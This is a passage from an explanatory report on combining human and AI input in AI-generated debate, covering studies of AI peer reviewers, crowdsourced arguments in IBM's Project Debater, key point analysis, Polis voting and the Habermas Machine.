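| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Reviewers on the all-AI panel shared 76% of their criticisms with at least one other member, compared with 55% on the all-human panel. Replacing one person with an AI does not reduce the number of unique, fully positive criticisms, and it removes about three weaker ones. Replacing all three people halves the number of unique, fully positive criticisms. The first AI reviewer overlaps with the human reviewers only slightly more than they overlap with each other, but the second and third mostly repeat the first.

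The last column exaggerates the loss because it leaves out good points that all three AIs make, even though the authors still hear them. If two or three members made each shared point, the all-AI panel supplied roughly four or five distinct good points per paper, the all-human panel six to eight, and the panel of two humans and one AI six or seven. The mixed panel still does better than the all-AI panel, but by a smaller margin than in the last column.

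Kim, Yoon and colleagues also tried using GPT-5.4 to discard weak criticisms. This reduced the number of unique, fully positive criticisms from 3.9 to 1.9 for three humans, and from 1.8 to 1.2 for three AIs. The AI filter removed a larger share of the good human criticisms than of the good AI ones, a problem one would also fear with the automatic evaluators in *Argument Collapse*.

Some evidence supports combining AIs. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran the same reviewing software on six models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors and all six together caught 83.3%, so the other five caught about two fifths of the errors the best one missed. That gain is worth having where computing is cheap. But if the six had missed errors independently, together they would have caught over 99%. A model wrote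 the planted errors, which may have made them easier for other models to find.

### Field conventions and lost pages

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers from written comments by the scientists in the study of *Nature*-family papers. The most common, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a subfield's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. The criticism was accurate by general open-science standards but irrelevant to this paper. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

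In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that an AI had wrongly described something as missing from the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described that correction and gave an equation for it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the length of the material. When the manuscript, supplements and code exceed what a model can process at once, the software summarises them and loses details.

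The AI reviewers' strengths were mostly in work that people find tedious, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the submitted code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's formula with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the paper had used. The expert admitted to not checking code regularly, since it takes too long.

Other studies find a similar split between human and AI critics. Nguyen and colleagues grouped comments by AI systems and human reviewers on 70 machine learning papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. AI systems wrote about two thirds of the comments on experiments and mathematical derivations. The human reviews came from conferences held in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to contain much AI writing.

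*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. Objections that a paper had not compared its method with enough alternatives were more common in the models' reviews, while questions about how much computing the method needed were more common in the human reviews. People may ask about computing because they have had to run such methods on a limited budget.

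For AI-generated debate, this suggests letting advocates check each other's figures and asking people broader questions, such as whether a comparison is the right one, whether anyone in the field would care about a defect, and whether somebody has already tried the idea.

### AI reviews at a real conference

AAAI, a large AI conference, tested combining human and AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to the human ones. The software examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature and criticised its own draft, for less than a dollar per paper.

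Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

Among reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, 46.6% agreed the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions of the reviews, not whether decisions improved.

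In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in computer code. People who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. The human's main contribution at that time was to remove the model's false alarms.

### Human reviewers who consult a model

A mixed panel is only mixed if its human members think for themselves. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often reviewers of the same ICLR paper raised the same problem. For two reviews that raise sets of problems *A* and *B*, the overlap is

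|*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

so if one review raises six problems, another raises nine and they have one in common, the overlap is one sixth. The average rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. The reviews were no shorter, but a third reviewer now added 5.46 new problems instead of 6.12.

AI writing seems to be part of the reason that overlap between reviews has risen. When a detector flagged two reviews of a paper as written or edited by AI, they overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To test whether a shared style could produce this difference, Gusev had a model polish or rewrite older human reviews, which raised overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and put them in their own words, which a detector can't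 identify.

The loss is still modest, since a third reviewer finds more than five new problems. But given this trend, older comparisons may overstate how much people will contribute in future. A debate organiser who wants independent objections should care more about where a contributor got an objection than about who typed it.

### When the expert is the one who is wrong

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models that Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked the scientists to rate. The next versions were not clearly better at finding the good points that humans had made. GPT-5.4 found 26.6% of them, down from 32.3% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 39.0%, up from 38.4% for Opus 4.5. But models have improved a great deal since then, and on some technical questions they are now more reliable than the people checking them.

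*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers from physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved 49 of them when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have failed several more. When the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's.

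The more reliable the model, the less an objection to its answer should count, even if the objector is just as good as before. Let *a* be the chance that the answer is right, *h* the chance that a person objects to a wrong answer and *f* the chance that the person objects to a right one. The chance that an objection is justified is

(1 − *a*)*h* / ((1 − *a*)*h* + *af*)

As a model gets more accurate, a smaller share of an expert's objections to its answers are justified. For example, a careful expert might object to 80% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, 91% of the expert's objections are justified. If it is right 98% of the time, as in *TheoPhysEval*, only 25% are. The expert's error rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any fixed rates.

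This applies to calculations with a definite answer. Human objectors do better on proofs, which leave more room for judgement. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined 25 proofs that three AI graders had passed and a human grader had failed. A stronger model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the human on 15 of them. Some of these disputes concern conventions, such as whether a contestant may cite a well-known theorem without proving it.

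An objection to the reasoning can also be sound when the answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), frontier models reached the correct final answer in 154 of 237 worked solutions, but 24 of those 154 contained an error in the steps leading to it. A reader who only wants the answer can ignore such an objection, but it may matter a lot to someone deciding whether the method would work in another case.

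Some apparent model mistakes come from the grading or the question. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded physics tests. The paper separates real model errors from correct answers that the grader did not recognise in another mathematical form, and from questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in *TheoPhysEval* is close to the last kind. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the wording.

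A human objection is therefore most likely to be wrong when it disputes a well-defined calculation of a kind that the model nearly always gets right. It deserves more weight when it concerns something the calculation leaves out. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole research projects, lists a lack of expert intuition among the ways GPT-6 Astra fails. In one example, the agents analysed the sources of error without considering that highly excited atoms decay. Chandra and colleagues add, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at judging which problems are worth pursuing and slow to change direction when a problem proves too hard.

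Even a doubtful objection can be worth putting to the advocates, since the physicists would not have found their own errors without the disagreement. If the objection is about a calculation, the advocates can rerun the numbers, and the reader should see the result next to the objection. An objection about a field's conventions is harder for the advocates to settle, because two advocates on the same model may both not know the convention and agree that the expert is wrong.

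## Collecting arguments from a crowd and merging duplicates

A designer can collect people's arguments first and have the AI argue from them, instead of putting people's objections to advocates that have already made their case. IBM tried this in 2019 with Speech by Crowd, which turned short arguments from the public into a speech for each side. The system grew out of Project Debater, IBM software that had drawn on about 400 million articles to argue live against champion debaters.

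IBM showed the system at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas in January 2019, and visitors and people online argued about whether "we should adopt vegetarianism". According to The Next Web's *IBM teaches AI to debate humans by crowdsourcing arguments* (2019), the speech in favour covered disease, discrimination against vegetarian cultures and demand for meat substitutes. The speech against cited "a massively negative impact on meat production".

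### The Cambridge Union debate

On 21 November 2019, IBM took the system to the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, for a debate on whether AI will bring more harm than good. In the week before, people submitted over 1,100 arguments through a website. *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* (Kahn, 2019) reports that the software classed 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded some as irrelevant. It then reduced each side to five themes.

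Project Debater gave the opening speech for both teams, and two human speakers on each team then continued the debate. The audience of 300 voted 52.1% against the motion. The vote is weak evidence about the crowd's contribution, because both teams' opening speeches used it.

Mitchell's *Debating with Robots* lists the ten points that remained. The points in the speech for the motion were that AI has limited moral judgement, amplifies bias, destroys jobs, makes people lazy and helps rogue actors. Those in the opposing speech were that AI would reduce drudgery, give people more leisure, create jobs, advance medicine and transport, and improve quality of life. A current model could probably produce most of these from the motion alone.

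Mitchell found that the speeches developed each point only "cosmetically". The passage on employment, for example, mostly repeated that people would lose their jobs. Mitchell suggests that the website was partly responsible, because its text box held only a few hundred characters and contributors couldn't add links or other evidence. If so, some of the most useful material was lost before the software processed the submissions. Mitchell does not count how many distinct arguments were lost between the submissions and the ten points.

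The human speakers used the machine's openings. They referred to Project Debater 17 times, six of those times to specific arguments. Sharmila Parmanand, speaking for the motion, answered the opposing claim that AI reduces human error by arguing that its reputation for reducing error would make its biases harder to notice. In an AI-generated debate, the advocates would have to test arguments this way.

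### From submissions to a speech

IBM told AI Business that the crowd version of Project Debater had to detect which side each contribution supported, recognise paraphrases, find themes and judge quality. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Slonim, 2021) describes how Project Debater handled most of these steps.

After the open call, stance detection sorts the arguments into those for and against the motion. Given the motion "We should embrace the free market" and the argument that government intervention guards against monopolies, an early version of the software identified that the argument favoured intervention and that intervention is the opposite of free markets, so it counted the argument against the motion. Later versions learned from roughly 100,000 labelled examples. Mistakes at this step are embarrassing because they make a speaker help the other side, as happened at Cambridge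 when the software used an argument about bias to support the case for AI.

The next step is to score quality. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, had ten people rate each of 30,497 arguments. The raters said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stood in a speech, whatever their own opinion. Raters who tended to agree with others counted for more:

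score = (total reliability of raters who said yes) / (total reliability of all raters)

If three raters have reliabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two say yes, the score is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. A simple average would give 0.67.

The raters agreed only weakly about quality. Their average agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument supported. When Gretz and colleagues split each set of ten raters into two groups of five, the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.42.

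Raters answering this question also favour polished writing. One argument for student loans, containing the phrase "for reach excelent education", scored 0.05. The argument was weak, but a resident who described the ambulance route just as clumsily might score badly too. An automatic scorer trained on such ratings could therefore discard a valuable fact because of poor spelling, as well as favouring common arguments as other evaluators do.

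The software then groups the remaining arguments that have similar meanings and keeps one from each group. It sorts these into themes, rephrases them and fits them into a speech template. A template line that works for one topic can be inappropriate for another. Slonim gives the example of a line saying that people enjoy gambling, so we should fix it instead of eliminating it. The software reused that line for assisted suicide.

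The whole process took about two minutes for the Cambridge submissions, according to Kahn (2019) in *IBM’s A.I. Can Now Mine People’s Collective Thoughts*.

### Could an expert have written the list in advance?

Key point analysis lists the main arguments and how many people made each, which a decision-maker may want instead of a speech. In a sample on banning homeschooling, 61 arguments matched the key point that mainstream schools are essential for social skills, and 20 matched the point that parents are not qualified to teach.

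Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, tested whether the crowd was needed to write a list of key points. A professional debater who had not seen the crowd's arguments received 28 controversial topics and had ten minutes per side to think of key points, keeping at most seven. Eight people then matched each of 6,568 crowd arguments to the debater's list, and the researchers counted a match if at least 60% of the eight chose the same key point.

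The debater's key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 22.8% were ambiguous because no option was chosen by 60% of the raters. Only 4.7% clearly matched none of the key points.

So one knowledgeable person can spend 20 minutes on a topic and predict most of what a crowd will say about it, and a current model presumably can too. Asking a crowd for the main arguments is then mostly a way to learn how common they are. When the aim is to find what the advocates missed, the predicted list is more useful for filtering out the expected arguments. The 4.7% comes to about 11 arguments per topic, few enough for one person to read. Bar-Haim and colleagues suggest this use, which they call novelty detection.

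One of the leftover arguments against human cloning was that the world is already overpopulated. About 53 arguments per topic were ambiguous. One was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views keep their children from hearing any others. The raters were torn between "Homeschools cannot be regulated / standardized" and "Parents are not qualified as teachers", neither of which is the same objection.

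The crowd also missed or rarely made many of the expert debater's points. The researchers later dropped 135 of the debater's 378 key points, more than a third, because fewer than three arguments matched each one.

The 72.5% figure probably overstates how well an expert could predict the objections that matter most. The arguments came from the collection by Gretz and colleagues, in which 280 contributors, mostly paid online workers, wrote arguments of at most 210 characters about 71 general controversies. Few could have had special knowledge of most of the topics. A debater can guess what a stranger will say about homeschooling but could not guess a local fact, such as which street the ambulances use. Bar-Haim and colleagues also removed low-scoring arguments before the test. The remaining unmatched arguments scored lower on average than those matching one key point (0.75 against 0.84), so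 the filter had probably removed other arguments that would not have matched.

### How merging loses a rare objection

Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, replaced the expert with an algorithm that takes key points from the submissions themselves:

1. Choose short, single-sentence submissions with high quality scores as candidates.
2. Match every submission to its closest candidate, provided that the match is close enough.
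3. Rank the candidates by their number of matches.
4. Remove any candidate that closely matches a higher-ranked one, and reassign its submissions.
5. Keep the top of the list.

The automatic list of key points did about as well as the expert's on ten pairs of topic and side. When the software assigned every argument to a key point, 69.6% of the assignments were correct with the automatic list and 70.8% with the expert's.

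A rare objection can fail at almost any of these steps. It may need more than one sentence to explain, or its author may write badly. Even a clear, short version will rank low because few people make it. If 1% of people know some fact and 100 people contribute, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance that three or more do, which was the cut-off in *From Arguments to Key Points*, is only 8%. In the New York Times debates, nearly all the arguments that a pool of five models missed were each made by only one contributor, so a cut-off of three would remove most of the arguments that people were asked to supply.

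Merging comments can also change what people said. When the algorithm analysed a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, the top key point was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", matched to 9% of the comments. The closest matches, which included "Traffic flow is terrible!", didn't mention a monorail, so one person's proposal came to represent many people who had only complained about traffic. If the algorithm had picked a complaint as the key point instead, the monorail proposal would have been lost.

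Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, found similar errors in a later version of the dataset that researchers use to test these systems. On three topics, annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments filed under a key point shared its reasoning. Almost half of the key points could be removed without losing a distinct idea. When a language model with no special training grouped the arguments, 86% shared their key point's reasoning, and 95% of the key points were distinct.

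People disagree about what counts as a duplicate. On compulsory vaccination for children, an annotator merged the key point that vaccinations are necessary to protect others into "Child vaccination saves lives". These are different arguments for a reader deciding whether to make vaccination compulsory, because danger to others is a common reason for forcing people to do something instead of just advising it.

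For one topic, Shi and Cocarascu also rechecked the arguments labelled as matching no key point. Annotators found a suitable key point for about two thirds of them. A novelty filter will therefore raise many false alarms, but checking each one only takes as long as reading a sentence. Arguments wrongly filed under a key point are a more serious loss, because nobody has a reason to look for them there.

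### Minority points in AI summaries

Most organisers today would skip the algorithm and ask a language model to summarise the submissions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. It collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

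People who thought that most Americans disagreed with them were represented less well, scoring up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that the study's software identified as having unusual content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The gaps are small but consistent across most models. A small model trained on human ratings produced the scores, which correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48. The scores do not measure how many of people's points were lost entirely.

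The same study found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off, so collecting more submissions than that may not help.

Smaller studies of other material also suggest that models can miss unusual content. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes in people's responses to virtual-reality training. Three of these were absent from both analyses by GPT-4o, now an old model. The human analysis also gave more weight to distress and personal context. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of legal cases and found that five leading models did worst on rare items such as settlements. Having a model work through the documents in chunks raised the share of facts recovered by 28 points on average. It might also help to have a model read submissions in batches and add each new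 point to a running list, instead of summarizing them all at once.

Giving models a fixed list of categories can hide their disagreement about what a comment mainly argues. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models told support from opposition with average accuracies of 93–96%, but when they could name the main argument freely, they split three or four ways on 78% of the comments. With a list of 17 categories written by experts, they split that widely on only 12%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the differences without resolving them, although some of the original differences may have been only in wording.

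A convenience store worker wrote that compulsory stock levels would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "Inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but a reader who saw only the first would not learn about the spoiled food. An easy safeguard is to keep each original submission attached to the key point that replaced it, so that advocates and readers can check the original.

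### How to ask

The wording of a request limits the answers an organiser can get. Asking "Do you agree?" measures support for arguments that somebody has already thought of. Slonim told Kahn that Speech by Crowd was better than a poll because people could answer in their own words, which allows a broader range of views. To find omissions, an organiser would more naturally ask "What is missing?", request a specific fact or experience, and leave room for a source. This advice rests on reasoning, since none of these studies compared two wordings of the same request.

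Asking people for their unusual opinions probably won't work. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people who thought they held a minority view and the people whose answers were actually unusual overlapped by less than 10%. One person who used AI to help ferment kombucha did not feel part of any minority. Others felt they were in a minority but gave common answers. It is better to ask everyone for what they know and let whoever compares the answers find the rare ones.

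In the AI safety tests described earlier, Shi, Christ and colleagues found that raters who saw a model's answers first did worse on the items the model got wrong. Najera and colleagues had one person label the main argument in 40 comments, then look at the models' labels and revise. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels resembled one that a model had given, and the other nine resembled neither the models' labels nor the annotator's original ones. Seeing the models' labels seemed to draw the annotator towards them in some cases and prompt new ideas in others. The result is only suggestive, because the study had one annotator and nobody who revised without seeing the labels. It does support asking people both before and after they see a model's answers, and adding the second answers to the first instead of replacing them.

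Whom an organiser asks may matter more than how the arguments are collected or merged. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million public comments on proposed American regulations. About 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. When models gave feedback on the same kind of proposals, only 18–30% of it matched what people had said, and it lacked the citations and first-hand experience found in human comments. The models covered 68% of the claims made by government commenters but as little as 26% of those made by labour unions, and telling them to adopt a persona did not fix this. For a workplace rule, an organiser with a limited budget should therefore approach the union before hiring a general panel.

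Experts know more about conventions and flaws in method, as the reviews of scientific papers showed, while the people affected know more about local facts and interests. A recruited panel of 300 Americans can show how common a view is, but it is unlikely to include the people affected by a local issue, such as traders who unload their market stalls at dawn.

An open call can reach such a person without the organiser knowing that they exist, but it also attracts duplicates. A 2017 American proceeding on internet regulation received 25 million comments, many from campaigns that gave people a text to submit. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before extracting claims, which is sensible for anyone who wants distinct arguments. Such comments can affect rules, and agencies had adopted the wording of 26% of those that Spangher and colleagues linked to provisions the agencies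 had added.

Bonuses can reward approval or novelty. Gretz and colleagues promised contributors extra money for arguments that raters would use in a speech. That makes sense for a speech, but it encourages people to write fluent, familiar arguments. Paying for anything new would also reward confused or irrelevant arguments, since these may match nothing already collected. Either bonus also gives people a reason to submit AI-written text. A reasonable compromise would be to pay for an argument only if it matches none of the key points already collected and a second person, who can see the contributor's source, judges it relevant.

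## Deliberation platforms: voting on statements and criticising AI drafts

Speech by Crowd used software to sort, score and merge the arguments people submitted, without involving them further. Deliberation platforms let participants do some of this work. On Polis, they vote on each other's statements. In the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, they criticise a text that an AI model has drafted from their opinions.

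### How Polis turns votes into groups

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt and usually some opening statements from the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but can't reply to anyone. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

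1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not voted, the software fills in the average vote on that statement.
2. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using the two directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
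4. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

The software never processes the text of a statement, so bad spelling can't lower the statement's score unless it puts voters off. In IBM's system, bad spelling could lower the score directly.

In an early conversation in Taiwan about regulating Uber, nearly 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. The software found one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted Uber drivers to have liability insurance. Small changes in framing mattered, as the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve.

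### Scoring agreement across groups

The obvious way to report the results is to list the statements with the most support. *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, a 2022 paper on this problem, points out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the first set will appear on the list. Polis therefore also calculates a score that requires support in every group:

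group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Small and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus", and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the other name. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a value of one half in each group and stop two or three early votes from producing an extreme score.

Suppose a conversation has a group of 100 people and a group of 40, and everyone votes on three statements:

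| Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 40 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 110 | 81/102 × 31/42 = 0.59 |
| 95 | 4 | 99 | 96/102 × 5/42 = 0.11 |
| 99 | 12 | 111 | 100/102 × 13/42 = 0.30 |

The third statement has one more supporter than the first but scores about half as much, because most of the smaller group did not agree with it. Scoring statements by their support across groups is a form of bridging. Community Notes has the same aim but uses matrix factorization, which places people on a continuous scale instead of in groups. Scores are comparable only within one conversation, because they depend on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and about 0.33 if there are five.

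Another Polis statistic may be more useful to a debate organiser looking for objections. It divides a group's estimated rate of agreement by the rate among everyone else. For the second statement in the table, this is 0.94/0.12, or about 8. The statement is useless as common ground, but it is a claim that one group makes and the other doesn't accept, so an opposing advocate should have to answer it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar use in Taiwan, where organisers took divisive Polis statements on AI regulation to a discussion event. People debated the statements there and then voted on them again.

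### Why a little-known fact scores badly

A pass counts as a vote in the consensus formula. Suppose a resident submits the statement "The high street is the ambulance route to the hospital." In the group of 100, 30 people know this and agree, as do 12 in the group of 40. Everyone else passes. The score is 31/102 × 13/42 = 0.09, lower than any score in the table, although nobody disagreed.

Passes can also keep people from seeing the statement at all. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and the software's code. The chance that a participant sees a particular statement next is proportional to its priority:

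priority = [*a* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + *E*) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, *a* is (agrees + 1)/(*S* + 2), *p* is (passes + 1)/(*S* + 2), and *E* is larger for statements that separate people on the map. The last factor favours new statements. Before anyone votes, *a* and *p* are both one half. If the first five people pass, *a* falls to 1/7, *p* rises to 6/7, and the priority falls by a factor of nearly 500 if *E* is unchanged. Disagreement also lowers the priority. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed, if *E* is the same for both.

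Polis chose statements with equal probability, without these weights, until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

Polis lets organisers export the votes, so they can search for statements with many passes and almost no disagreement. Somebody still has to read those statements, and most will probably not be overlooked good points. Gelauff found that statements organisers later removed had a pass rate 6.7 points higher than comparable ones, but not clearly more disagreement, so a pass may just mean that the statement was confusing or irrelevant.

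### Statements that few participants see

Organisers can remove statements or require approval before anyone sees them. Across Gelauff's conversations, they rejected 45% of the roughly 37,000 submitted statements. The median rate per conversation was lower, at 30% where many statements were open for voting and 14% where few were. Some filtering is sensible, as in the Uber conversation, where organisers removed about half the statements because they were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. But participants are not told when an organiser rejects their statement. If an organiser rejected a statement about "the ambulance route" as a repeat of one about "emergency access", the resident who wrote it would not know to object that the points are different.

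Participants also spend little time on the platform. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% returned. In the more open conversations, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements. An objection submitted on the last day will therefore reach few of the people who have already voted.

Small and colleagues advise against prompts that ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Should we ban all guns?", which is the form most debate motions take. A broader question, such as what would change if the high street closed to cars, should work better. An organiser could then enter the advocates' main claims as opening statements, so that people vote on them and add what is missing.

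The groups should be read with some caution. The map in the Uber conversation captured only 28% of the variation in votes. The software also starts each calculation from its previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, and the result differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations, though neither number is necessarily more correct. A different grouping changes the consensus scores and which groups appear to hold an objection. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting ends.

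### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK. The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

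1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software treats the predictions as votes in an election.
3. The members rank the leading drafts, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winning draft.
5. The system uses the opinions, the draft and the criticisms to produce revised statements. Members rank these and then choose between the best original and the best revision.

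One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never speak to each other.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no round of criticism. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

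Using members' criticisms produced statements they liked better. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To check whether members simply liked whatever came last, after they had put in more work, Tessler and colleagues ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

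This is good evidence that human objections can improve an AI-written text in the opinion of the people who raised them. It is weaker evidence that they make the text more accurate, because the Habermas Machine does not check facts, and a false objection can increase a statement's popularity as easily as a true one can.

### How much of the minority's view survived

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the system ignored minorities. They used a language model to convert each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, and measured its position on a line running from "agree" to "disagree" on the question. They then treated each group statement as a mixture:

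statement = *w* · (minority position) + (1 − *w*) · (majority position)

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its weight *w*, the text's position on a line from the majority's opinions (0) to the minority's (1), rose from 0.29 in the first drafts to 0.36 in the revisions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals mainly to the majority, so the minority criticises it and the revision moves towards them.

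A statement's position on a line does not show which points it includes, though. A revised statement on the high street could concede more to people who oppose the closure without mentioning ambulances, or it could add an exemption for ambulances without becoming less favourable to the closure, particularly if the resident who raised the point supports the closure.

An average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) makes this criticism and examines what a voting rule could guarantee to, say, 30% of the participants.

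A rare objection can also be lost because the election can only choose among existing drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the system did nothing to keep the drafts varied beyond checking for exact repeats. If every draft leaves out the resident's point about ambulances, no method of counting votes can restore it. The resident's best chance is to point out the omission during the round of criticism.

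### A map of objections or a single text

The platforms differ in how they preserve an objection, which is important for someone supplying objections to a debate. Polis keeps the statement about ambulances as a separate sentence, with each group's votes beside it. The Habermas Machine might turn it into a proposal to close the street to everything except emergency vehicles. That may well be a better policy, but a reader of the final text can't tell who asked for the exemption or whether anyone disputed it.

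Polis loses the reasoning behind people's views, because contributors have only 140 characters and nobody replies to them. A vote to agree also doesn't show whether the voter thinks a statement is important or merely true, so Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important. The typical conversation in Gelauff's collection had 128 statements, too many to show a reader without selecting among them. The Habermas Machine gives people more room to explain themselves and produces a result short enough to read in a minute, but that result leaves out the disagreement a judge would want to know about.

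Polis output is therefore the better source for AI-generated debate. But the Habermas Machine process also produces useful criticisms, which members write before the model incorporates them into a revised draft. These are human-sourced objections to an AI-written text, and an organiser could give them to the advocates word for word.

### Criticisms of AI mediation

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine CACM, Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating, and that friction between people helps them understand each other's values. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think an AI is neutral.

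In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that private, written exchanges may do little for trust and empathy, but reply that privacy can make people more candid and that a cheap online process can include many who would never get a seat at a meeting. Participants usually felt they had influenced the result and often said they had learned about other views. Tessler and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a policy needs personal trust between the participants to last.

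The loss of personal contact matters less in debate between AIs, because the reader would never have met the advocates. The worry about apparent neutrality applies more directly, because readers could scrutinise a smooth summary of "what people said" less than either advocate's speech.

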